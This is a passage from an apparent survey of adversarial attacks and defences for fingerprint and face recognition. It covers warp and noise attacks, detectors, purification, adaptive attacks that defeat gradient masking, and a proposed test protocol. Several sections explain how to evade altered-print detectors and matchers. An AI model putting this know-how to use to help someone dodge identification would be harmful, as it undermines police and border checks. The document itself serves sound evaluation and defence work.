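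### Would a smooth digital change leave the same signs?

A detector that looks for abrupt changes in ridge direction and unusual clusters of minutiae probably wouldn't catch AdvBiom. AdvBiom's warp bends the print without tearing it, so the ridge directions still change smoothly and the polynomials fitted to them can largely follow. Moving the minutiae also doesn't create a cluster like the one along a scar. The density map counts minutiae within a circle of radius 40 pixels, and a circle that size still overlaps 69% of its old position after moving 20 pixels. Since AdvBiom moves each minutia in a random direction, many of the remaining differences would cancel out.

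The detector by Yoon and colleagues flags a print when its "fingerprintness" is below 0.60, with a false alarm rate of 1%. AdvBiom's prints average 0.86 on a later measure with the same name, which suggests that the detector would miss many of them. This is only a rough comparison because the two measures are not identical.

FingerSafe's noise may be easier to spot. If it turns the ridges by different amounts in neighbouring patches, the polynomials can't fit them well and the error rises. But if it turns a whole region by the same 12 degrees, the polynomials still fit and the error stays close to zero. Someone who knew about the detector could add a term to FingerSafe's loss that favours smooth turns.

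A neural detector might find other traces, such as the faint texture that AdvBiom's autoencoder leaves in a redrawn print. Nobody seems to have tested detectors of altered fingers on AdvBiom or FingerSafe images. The experiment would be easy, since the detectors and the attacks both exist.

### The 2025 face recognition challenge

The best recent comparison of defences under common rules comes from face recognition. *Adversarial Attack Challenge for Secure Face Recognition 2025* (Tremoço, Medvedev and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which software had to perform two tasks. One was to detect whether a photograph was clean or attacked, and the other was to keep recognising people correctly under attack.

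The organisers gave teams clean and attacked photographs from two public collections, CelebA and LFW, covering ten kinds of attack. The hidden test set had 11,000 clean pairs of the same person, 100,000 pairs of different people, 44,000 evasion attacks and 220,000 impersonation attacks. The organisers computed the gradient attacks on ArcFace, which was not in the competition, so those attacks had to transfer to the competing systems.

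Two of the four attacks in the test were gradient methods, SI-FGSM and PI-FGSM. The third drew a grid of black lines over the face. The fourth changed the most significant bits of the pixel values, which affect brightness most, and left visible damage. Only PI-FGSM had also been used in training.

| Detector | Attacks missed | Clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|
| BioLab-0 | 0.19% | 3.47% |
| BioLab-1 | 0.16% | 16.98% |
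| Team-Roma | 8.73% | 0.43% |
| Polish Samurai | 0.49% | 15.21% |
| SaeidUCC | 100% | 0% |

The winning entry, BioLab-0, used a small network trained to recognise each of the ten training attacks, then summed the scores for those attacks to decide whether an image had been attacked. The last-placed entry classified every image as clean, so it ranked first for avoiding false alarms but detected no attacks.

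The grid was the hardest attack to detect, although any person would notice it at once. Given one attacked and one clean image, Team-Roma's detector would pick out the attacked one 77% of the time for the grid, compared with 99% across all the attacks. Detectors trained on faint noise can therefore miss a large, regular pattern. They might also miss palm patches and redrawn ridges, though these target the structure of a print, while the black grid does not target the structure of a face.

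For the recognition task, the organisers combined the equal error rate under attack (EER) with the attack success rate (ASR):

$$\text{robustness}=(1-\text{EER})\,(1-\text{ASR}).$$

The next table shows attack success rates for three of the four entries. It omits Gradient Ascent's other entry, which performed almost the same as the one shown.

| | Team-Roma | Gradient Ascent | SaeidUCC |
|---|---|---|---|
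| Defence | Gaussian blur | Learned image restoration | Adversarial training |
| EER on clean images | 4.11% | 12.90% | 39.24% |
| Black grid | 71.09% | 73.15% | 53.83% |
| Changed bits | 81.75% | 99.95% | 94.98% |
| PI-FGSM, evasion | 40.63% | 27.57% | 41.15% |
| SI-FGSM, evasion | 14.00% | 20.81% | 41.30% |
| PI-FGSM, impersonation | 19.84% | 13.87% | 46.82% |
| SI-FGSM, impersonation | 6.10% | 10.86% | 47.08% |
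| Overall robustness | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.24 |

SaeidUCC's recogniser hardly recognised faces even before any attack, with an equal error rate of 39.24% when guessing gives 50%. Its result is therefore very weak evidence about adversarial training, and we can't conclude from it that blur works where adversarial training fails. The recogniser did best against the grid, probably because an attack can't do much harm to a system that is already close to guessing.

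Team-Roma also started with a better recogniser, pretrained on a large outside collection of faces, although the organisers write that all models used only the data provided. Blur and learned restoration each did better against some attacks. Nobody reported results for the same recogniser with and without its defence.

Tremoço and colleagues conclude that evasion did more damage than impersonation for every team, but their table shows the opposite for SaeidUCC. Mahmoudifar (2026), in *Security Evaluation of CNN-based Authentication System under Adversarial Attack*, also found impersonation easier, in white-box tests on another face recogniser. The threshold may partly explain the disagreement, because a stricter one makes evasion easier and impersonation harder.

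Mahmoudifar tried four simple filters, including blur and JPEG compression, and all gave only partial protection. They would be a worse choice for fingerprints. Blur weakens all stripes with the same spacing equally, whatever their direction, so if the noise has the same spacing as the ridges, the estimated ridge direction stays wrong.

### Straightening a bent print

Repair is most promising for a smooth warp. Researchers have worked for years on correcting such warps because skin distorts naturally. Feng's lecture slides, *Fingerprint Recognition*, cover detecting and correcting distorted prints as a main topic, alongside estimating ridge direction.

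Correction means estimating the warp and applying its inverse. This is manageable with the skin distortion model that AdvBiom borrows from Si and colleagues, because it describes a distortion with only two numbers. A program could try many pairs of values, straighten the print with each, and keep the pair that gives the most natural ridge spacing and direction.

The estimate doesn't have to be perfect. If a print 300 pixels wide has stretched by 10% and a program estimates the stretch at 8%, the error at the edges falls from 15 pixels to about 3, which a matcher tolerates. However, a print with ridges 9.9 pixels apart looks the same as one with ridges 9 pixels apart that has stretched evenly by 10%, so from a single print, software can detect uneven stretching much more easily than even stretching.

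AdvBiom's warps are also three times as strong as natural ones. A program that searched only the range covering 95% of natural distortions would miss about half of AdvBiom's random multipliers, though a defender who knew this could widen the search. There seems to be no published test of distortion correction on AdvBiom's prints, so the evidence for it comes from natural distortion.

### Smoothing the ridge flow

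The polynomials that detect altered prints can also repair an orientation field. The software fits them to the estimated directions, which corrects scattered errors, and then uses the smooth result to choose its Gabor templates. For example, if noise has turned a fifth of the blocks in an area by 30 degrees, averaging the doubled angles gives a direction only about 5 degrees off.

But smoothing can't correct an error that all the blocks share. If every block has turned by 12 degrees, so has the average. FingerSafe's loss rewards left and right turns equally, so neighbouring patches don't have to turn the same way, and smoothing might undo part of the damage. A stricter fit would remove more of the noise, but it would also flatten the true ridge flow around the centre of a loop.

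Li and colleagues' tests with enhancement filters come closest to an experiment on this, because they are the only ones described here that apply a repair step to images with noise aimed at ridge direction. With two of the three filters, the recogniser still accepted fewer than 6% of genuine pairs. The tests didn't include a separate step that fits a smooth ridge flow, so its effect on FingerSafe is unknown.

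### Removing noise without clean examples

Input purification uses a neural network to remove the perturbation before recognition. Training usually requires pairs of attacked and clean images. *Adversarial2Adversarial Defending against Adversarial Fingerprint Attacks without Clean Images* describes a way to do without the clean ones, based on an earlier method called Noise2Noise. The network receives one noisy copy of an image, x + n₁, and tries to predict another, x + n₂. If n₂ averages zero whatever x and n₁ are, then

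$$\mathbb E\lVert f(x+n_1)-(x+n_2)\rVert^2=\mathbb E\lVert f(x+n_1)-x\rVert^2+\mathbb E\lVert n_2\rVert^2 .$$

The last term doesn't depend on the network f, and f can't predict the random part of its target. The network therefore learns to predict the clean image x without ever being given it.

Purification with a network trained on two attacked copies of the same image works only if the attacks change the image in different ways, and adversarial noise doesn't vary randomly between copies. If both attacks darken the same pixel by 8 grey levels, the network learns that the darker value is correct. Noise that turns the ridges the same way in both copies would therefore remain after purification.

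The experiments show that the method resists attacks it was not trained on, but they tested software that detects fake fingers, not software that identifies people. A purifier could smooth away real minutiae without impairing a fake-finger detector.

### Bent, erased and rearranged ridges

Someone who knows how an image was warped can reverse the warp, apart from slight blurring, as long as it didn't fold the image. Some surgical changes can also be reversed in the image. In 1995, Florida officials arrested a man who had made Z-shaped cuts in his fingertips and swapped the triangular flaps of skin. Investigators put the pieces back together by hand in images of his prints, searched 71 million FBI records, and after two weeks identified him as a missing drug criminal.

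Erasing ridges is different because many prints then lead to the same image. Let M be the operation that turns a patch grey, and let x₁ and x₂ be two prints that differ only inside that patch. Any repair method R then gives

$$M(x_1)=M(x_2)\quad\Rightarrow\quad R\big(M(x_1)\big)=R\big(M(x_2)\big),$$

so it is wrong for at least one of the two. A better network can't change this. It can draw convincing ridges in the gap, but the minutiae it adds are guesses.

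The ridges around the grey patch only partly reveal what was erased. If six ridges enter on the left and seven leave on the right, at least one ridge must have started or forked inside, but that minutia could be almost anywhere in a patch 60 pixels wide. If six enter and six leave, the patch may have contained no minutiae, or a fork and an ending that cancel out. With a burnt finger, investigators may still be able to use the undamaged areas or, in rare cases, the deeper layer of skin that carries the same pattern. An image file has no deeper layer, so the missing ridges have to come from another picture of the finger.

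AdvBiom moves each minutia separately, which puts it somewhere between these cases. The altered print alone isn't enough to undo the change, but a police database still contains the original for comparison, and the horizontal and vertical parts of each shift always add up to 20 pixels.

A matcher designed to use the rule could correct the warp, align the two prints and look for partners whose horizontal and vertical shifts add up to between 18 and 22 pixels. This range assumes that the autoencoder draws each minutia within about 2 pixels of its target. The search would cover 320 square pixels around each minutia, about the same as the 314 in an ordinary search circle with a radius of 10 pixels, so false partners would be about equally common. The evader could respond by choosing a different total shift for each minutia, from 0 to 20 pixels. The matcher would then have to search about three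 times the area and would find about three times as many false partners.

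## How should a defence or a privacy tool be tested?

A designer who knows AdvBiom's 20-pixel rule can make a matcher search for displaced minutiae, and an evader who knows about the search can vary the distance. A test's result therefore depends on what each side knew and which side moved last. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) ask researchers to state a threat model that covers the opponent's goal, knowledge and capabilities. They advise assuming that the opponent knows how the defence works. A designer may keep a small secret, such as a random number, but only if it is easy to replace and nobody can work it out by querying the system.

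*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) gives an example of a complete claim: 90% accuracy within a budget of 0.031 (about 8/255) against an attacker with full white-box access. A similar claim for a photograph-protection tool might be: "With a budget of 8/255, a thief who has the tool's code gets a true accept rate of at most 5% from any of six named recognisers, each set to a false accept rate of 0.1%." A thief could disprove this by exceeding 5% on just one of those recognisers. FingerSafe's headline figure of "up to 94.12%" is much harder to refute because it describes only the best case.

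### Why 50% accuracy can mean opposite things

Verification accuracy is the share of all pairs that a recogniser judges correctly. If half the pairs are genuine,

$$\text{accuracy}=\tfrac12\big(\text{true accept rate}+1-\text{false accept rate}\big).$$

A recogniser that rejects everyone and one that accepts everyone both have an accuracy of 50%. The first has true and false accept rates of 0%, while the second has 100% for both. For the owner of a protected photograph, the first result is perfect protection, and the second means that any impostor can get in.

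Accuracy also depends on the proportion of genuine pairs. If only one pair in 100 is genuine, rejecting everyone is 99% accurate. The visible distortion that Malhotra and colleagues added to finger photographs reduced their network's accuracy to 55.47%. If half their pairs were genuine, that accuracy could come from either a true accept rate of 11% with no false accepts or a true accept rate of 100% with a false accept rate of 89%.

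A true accept rate isn't enough on its own either. Testers should set the threshold on clean images at a stated false accept rate and keep the same threshold for the altered ones. They should then measure the false accept rate again on the altered images, because noise that moves a print's features away from its owner's may move them towards somebody else's.

### Noise against unseen fake-finger detectors

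LivDet is a long-running competition for software that detects fake fingers, and its 2025 edition added an adversarial challenge. *LivDet2025* (Orrù, Micheletto and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers added noise to images of fake fingers to make them look live. They computed the noise using Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, on one surrogate, a general image network called VGG19 that they had fine-tuned on older fingerprint images. They then gave the images to three detectors that had not been used to make the noise. Each detector scores an image from 0 to 100, and a score of 50 or more counts as live.

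The published results cover seven sets of fakes. For one latex set, all three detectors have the same figures before and after the attack, probably because the same results were entered twice. The table combines the other six sets, with totals calculated from the published percentages. These totals cover 2,954 images, apparently those on which the noise had fooled VGG19.

| Detector | Fakes accepted, clean | Fakes accepted, with noise | No features extracted, clean | No features extracted, with noise |
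|---|---|---|---|---|
| jiiov | 25.9% | 40.6% | 0% | 0% |
| UNIFESP | 16.6% | 2.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Derm C | 17.8% | 0.03% | 10.2% | 57.3% |

The noise worked as intended only on jiiov, and only on four of the six sets. On one of those four, the share of fakes that jiiov accepted rose from 30.63% to 78.09%. UNIFESP caught more fakes with the noise than without it.

With Derm C, the noise often stopped the software from extracting any features, which counts as a rejection and so is a failure for someone using a fake finger. But the same failure in a matcher would be a success for someone trying to avoid a police search, or for the owner of a protected photograph. Testers therefore have to specify who the defender is before they can score such a result.

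An attacker can always choose to add no noise, so a detector's error rate under attack can't be lower than its error rate on the same fakes when they are clean. For UNIFESP, which Orrù and colleagues call the most robust detector overall because it accepted few of the noisy fakes, that clean error rate was 16.6%. UNIFESP was also so cautious that its system rejected 99.69% of genuine attempts in another part of the competition, where detectors worked together with a matcher.

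A test like this gives an optimistic view of robustness because it tries only one attack. The worst case is the highest success rate of any attack within the budget, and noise from a single surrogate gives only a lower bound on it. Orrù and colleagues suggest that UNIFESP did well because its design is poorly aligned with VGG19's gradients. If so, noise from a network more similar to UNIFESP might succeed. The choice of surrogate also made a large difference in Mamede and colleagues' tests on deepfake detectors.

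Carlini and colleagues recommend testing transfer attacks, as one check among several, with a surrogate as similar as possible to the defended model. Robustness to white-box attacks implies robustness to black-box ones, but not the other way round. Orrù and colleagues acknowledge that their attacks were "relatively naive and entirely black-box". They give no number for the perturbation budget, so readers can't tell whether slightly stronger noise would have changed the ranking.

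The organisers could run a stronger test without seeing anyone's source code. The submitted programs return a score for every image, and an attacker can estimate the gradient from those scores alone by querying repeatedly.

### Attacks built for the defence

An adaptive attack is one designed with knowledge of how a finished defence works. Athalye and colleagues studied nine defences from one 2018 conference and found that seven relied on what they call obfuscated gradients. These seven made the gradient useless to an attacker but left in place most of the perturbations that could fool the model. The researchers broke six of them completely and one partly.

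JPEG compression shows how this works. Compression rounds numbers, so a tiny change to a pixel usually changes nothing in the output, and the gradient is zero. PGD then has no direction to follow. Let g be the compression step and f the recogniser behind it. The attack runs the real g when it computes the output, but when it computes the gradient, it pretends that g left the image unchanged:

$$\nabla_x f\big(g(x)\big)\approx\nabla_z f(z)\Big|_{z=g(x)} .$$

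If a defence compresses the image, the attacker can compute the gradient as if the compression left the image unchanged. This approximation is good enough because a compressed image looks almost like the original. If a defence makes random changes, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws. With these two techniques, Athalye and colleagues reduced the accuracy of a group of image-transformation defences to 0%, although the strongest was originally reported to have an accuracy of over 60%.

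A traditional minutiae matcher could also appear to resist PGD only because PGD receives no useful gradient. Two of its steps, converting the image to black and white and thinning the ridges, have a gradient of zero almost everywhere. An adaptive attacker could keep the real steps when computing the output and replace them with a smooth curve from black to white when computing the gradient. This may not work for thinning, because Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) warn in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the substitution needs a step that is already almost differentiable.

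Athalye and colleagues list several signs of a faulty attack, such as a single-step attack outperforming an iterative one, or a larger perturbation budget failing to raise the success rate. The AdvBiom study shows the first sign, because the single-step FGSM did far more damage to DeepPrint than the iterative PGD did.

By 2020, nearly all new defences came with an adaptive test. Tramèr and colleagues examined 13 such defences and got past all of them. One, which they first expected to hold, used a classifier to name the object in an image, and then a separate detector for that class to accept or reject the image. The designers' own attack fooled the classifier and then tried to raise the scores of all the detectors for wrong classes. This wasted most of the attack's budget, because only the detector for the named class matters. Tramèr and colleagues instead picked one wrong class at a time,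 fooled the classifier into naming it and raised that detector's score. This lowered accuracy under attack from 30% to 11%.

Testers could easily make the same mistake with a border system that checks for altered prints before matching them. An evader needs a match score below the threshold and an image that the detector accepts. An attack that keeps lowering the score once it is below the threshold uses up budget needed to get past the detector. A good adaptive test would stop lowering the score at that point and use the remaining budget against the detector.

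Testers cannot rely on a standard attack, because for any given attack somebody can build a weak defence that happens to stop it. Tramèr and colleagues mention that AutoAttack, an automated collection of attacks, had been tried on four of the 13 defences they tested. In two cases it succeeded only partly, while their own attacks broke the defence completely.

A test described as adaptive can still be weak. *Enhancing Facial Privacy Protection via Weakening Diffusion Purification* (2025) presents a tool for protecting face photographs and has a section on "adaptive adversaries". These adversaries only smooth the picture with Gaussian and mean filters, which an attacker with no knowledge of the tool would also try.

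### A posted photograph can't be updated

The owner of a photograph can't change its noise once someone has copied it, so that noise has to work against every future recogniser. The designer of a recogniser can respond to a new attack by releasing a new version, which has to overcome only the noise already in the pictures. Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021) argue in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* that whoever collects the pictures can therefore respond last.

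Researchers tested the privacy tools Fawkes and LowKey on photographs of 530 celebrities. In each trial, they protected all of one person's online pictures, and a recogniser then tried to match new, unprotected pictures of that person with the collection. With an ordinary recogniser, protection raised the error rate from 8% to between 55% and 77%.

An opponent who knew about the tools removed this advantage. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues ran the tools on photographs of other people and trained the recogniser to treat the clean and protected versions as the same face. The error rate for protected users was then no higher than for the average user. This is easier than adversarial training because the noise doesn't change in response to the new model. They also trained a detector that found protected pictures with 99.8% precision and recall, so a collector could discard them and look for unprotected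 ones.

An opponent who knew nothing about the tools could wait for a newer recogniser. The April 2021 version of Fawkes worked against several older recognisers, but not against MagFace, which came out in March 2021, or against a version of OpenAI's CLIP model adapted to faces. LowKey worked against MagFace but not against CLIP. New noise could be designed to fool CLIP, but it wouldn't protect pictures that are already online. When half of a person's pictures had the older Fawkes noise and half had the newer, one recogniser's error rate was only 6%, compared with 100% when the newer noise was used alone.

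Commercial services also change over time. *Make Identity Unextractable yet Perceptible* (2025) describes tests on Face++, a commercial face recogniser, in which pictures protected by several noise-based methods still scored above the match threshold.

The argument also applies to fingerprints, perhaps more strongly, because a fingertip changes less over a lifetime than a face does. One difference is that a thief who wants to unlock somebody's bank account can't choose the bank's matcher. But the thief can choose how to clean up the photograph before making a fake finger, and the bank may replace its matcher for reasons of its own.

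Radiya-Dixit and colleagues point out that evasion favours the attacker, who acts second and can study the recogniser in use and adapt to it. That advantage may not last if an agency stores the altered image, because it can search again years later with better software.

If a tool used a random secret for each user, an opponent might be unable to train on its output, because noise made for one person would reveal little about noise made for another. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues write that existing tools don't do this, and that it wouldn't help against an opponent who waits. They conclude that people need laws restricting face recognition more than they need better noise.

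### The opponents FingerSafe has faced

FingerSafe's noise still worked after JPEG compression at every quality level Li and colleagues tried. A ResNet50 behind the MHS filter identified at most 1.47% of the compressed pictures.

Pictures on social media usually go through more than one change. In *Do Protective Perturbations Really Protect Portrait Privacy under Real-world Image Transformations?*, Sun, Lan and colleagues (2026) tested tools meant to stop people from editing portraits with AI. They compressed protected portraits, then halved their size, and measured how closely an edited protected picture resembled an edited clean one, where 1 means identical. For DF-RAP, a tool designed to survive compression, the similarity rose from 0.51 to 0.88, so most of the protection was gone. For FaceLock, it rose only from 0.52 to 0.60.

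FingerSafe's noise may survive resizing better than ordinary noise. When a picture is halved in size, ridges nine pixels apart end up 4.5 pixels apart, and noise with the same spacing shrinks with them, while finer noise would blur away. Testing each step of the upload process separately would show whether resizing explains the weaker protection after upload to Twitter and Facebook.

Li and colleagues trained recognisers on protected prints to simulate a company that scrapes protected photographs to build a recogniser for clean prints, a different purpose from that of the adaptive test on faces. Training on protected rather than clean prints reduced the share of clean prints that a ResNet50 identified from 93.38% to 80.88% behind the MHS filter, and from 72.79% to 47.79% behind the HG filter. FingerSafe hinders this use more than competing methods do, but doesn't prevent it.

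To measure how often a thief could identify protected photographs, which the 80.88% does not show, researchers would have to train a model on clean and protected versions of the same fingerprints. At FingerSafe's speed, protecting 10,000 prints would take about ten hours on similar hardware. The training might work less well than it did on faces if the noise has erased the faintest ridges.

Nobody seems to have published a test of FingerSafe against purification, correction of the ridge flow or training on the tool's output, though all three are obvious attacks. FingerSafe has therefore passed tests against attackers who use ordinary recognition software, but it hasn't been tested against one who adapts to the tool.

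### How much can 136 photographs show?

The sizes of the FingerSafe tests, 136 photographs in the laboratory and 80 after upload, are inferred from the published percentages. Nearly all the identification rates on HKPolyU are multiples of 1/136. For example, 0.74% is one photograph, 80.88% is 110 and 94.12% is 128. A few don't fit, perhaps because of typing errors or a missing photograph. The rates in the upload test go up in steps of 1.25 points, or 1/80. A test with 272 photographs could give the same percentages as one with 136 only if every count happened to be even, which is very unlikely.

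With 136 photographs, a result of 0% doesn't prove that the true rate is zero. If each photograph has an independent chance p of being identified, the chance of no successes at all is (1 − p)¹³⁶. Setting this to 5% gives the upper 95% bound:

$$p=1-0.05^{1/136}\approx 2.2\%.$$

FingerSafe's 0% results are therefore compatible with a thief who succeeds with one photograph in 46.

The usual textbook interval, which adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, fails here because it runs from 0% to 0%. Fogliato, Patil and Perona (2023), in *Confidence Intervals for Error Rates in 1:1 Matching Tasks*, recommend the Wilson interval when error rates are low. For an observed rate p̂ in n attempts, with z = 1.96, it is

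$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}} .$$

The table applies the formula to the inferred counts.

| Identification test | Count | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| FingerSafe, ResNet50 behind MHS | 1 of 136 | 0.74% | 0.1% to 4.0% |
| Clean prints after training on protected ones, same filter | 110 of 136 | 80.88% | 73.5% to 86.6% |
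| FingerSafe on Twitter, ResNet50 | 33 of 80 | 41.25% | 31.1% to 52.2% |
| PGD on Twitter, ResNet50 | 38 of 80 | 47.50% | 36.9% to 58.3% |
| FingerSafe on Facebook, ScatNet behind MHS | 42 of 80 | 52.50% | 41.7% to 63.1% |

FingerSafe's laboratory advantage behind filters is far too large to be chance, but its lead over PGD on Twitter could be. If both methods used the same 80 photographs, the fairest comparison counts only those on which one method failed and the other didn't. In the case most favourable to FingerSafe, PGD failed on the same 33 photographs as FingerSafe and on five more. Even then, if each of those five were equally likely to favour either method, there would be a 1 in 16 chance of all five favouring the same one.

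All of these intervals are too narrow if several photographs show the same finger. In an extreme case, the 136 photographs might come from 34 fingers, with four photographs of each finger that always succeed or fail together. The upper bound for a result of zero would then be 8.4% instead of 2.2%.

This problem is worse for false accept rates, because testers often compare every image with every other. Fogliato and colleagues simulated 50 people with five images each. Those 250 images gave 30,625 pairs from different people. Two equally accurate algorithms looked different under three of the six methods for computing intervals. The researchers recommend a Wilson interval adjusted for repeated people and images, and write that their findings also apply to fingerprints.

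### A test protocol

A test of a photograph-protection tool could start with one finger from each of 300 people. If a thief fails with every photograph, the upper 95% bound on the thief's success rate is just under 1%. The 300 prints give 44,850 pairs from different people, so a false accept rate of 0.1% would produce about 45 false accepts, enough to set a rough threshold. The testers would fix each recogniser's threshold on clean images. They would also record how strong the ridges are in every photograph, because the direction of faint ridges is easier to change.

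Testers give every method the same limits on pixel change, for example 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 grey levels, and plot the results as a curve. A method that doesn't improve as the limit rises probably has a faulty optimiser. Random noise of the same size serves as a control. Blurs, warps and redrawn skin have no natural pixel limit, so testers could instead compare methods at equal visibility. They could show people an original and an altered picture and ask which one is altered. People who guess will be right about 50% of the time, and each method could run at the strength where people are right 60% of the time.

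The recognisers should include at least two minutiae matchers, two networks trained on fingerprints and a hybrid. Each should run with and without enhancement filters, where its design allows this. One matcher should estimate ridge direction by a method that the tool's loss doesn't use. The testers should also hold back one recogniser until the tool is final, preferably one that came out after the tool, as a small test of how well the protection works against newer recognisers.

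Each photograph then faces several opponents:

| Opponent | Has | Does |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary thief | One protected photograph | Runs every recogniser and filter |
| Restorer | One protected photograph | Resizes, purifies or smooths the ridge flow first |
| Trainer | The tool's code and other people's prints | Trains a recogniser on clean and protected pairs |
| Collector | Ten protected photographs of one finger | Looks for ridges that agree across them |

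People other than the tool's designers should play the last three opponents, since designers have little reason to look hard for weaknesses. The main result is the strongest opponent's success rate, not the average. Testers should also report how many photographs at least one opponent broke, because two opponents who each break 10% can together break up to 20% if they succeed on different ones. A thief who tries six recognisers also gets more false matches. If each recogniser has a false accept rate of 0.1%, the combined rate can reach 0.6%, so the testers have to measure the rate for the whole combination.

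In a test of a recogniser's defence, the opponent is an evader or impostor. The opponent should have the full model, smooth substitutes for any steps without a useful gradient, several surrogate models and the option of adding no noise. The perturbation budget has to cover structural changes, such as moved minutiae and warps, as well as pixel noise. For printed patches, testers should report the share of pictures in which the attack succeeds, both with the patch and with bare hands.

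Fingerprint examiners would judge whether the altered image still shows the same finger. They would see altered pairs mixed with unaltered pairs from the same finger and similar-looking pairs from different people, without knowing which is which, and could answer "same", "different" or "inconclusive". If they still recognise the finger in most of the altered pairs that a matcher rejected, the matcher made a mistake that better software could correct. If they can't, the change may have removed the details that identify the finger, though later software might still find something the examiners missed.

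The report would give counts as well as percentages, with uncertainty intervals that account for some people appearing more than once. It would also give the result for each image, so that others can compare two methods on the same photographs. Carlini and colleagues also ask for public code and trained models. Fingerprints are harder to share for privacy reasons, but outside researchers could send their recognisers to the testers and get back only the scores.
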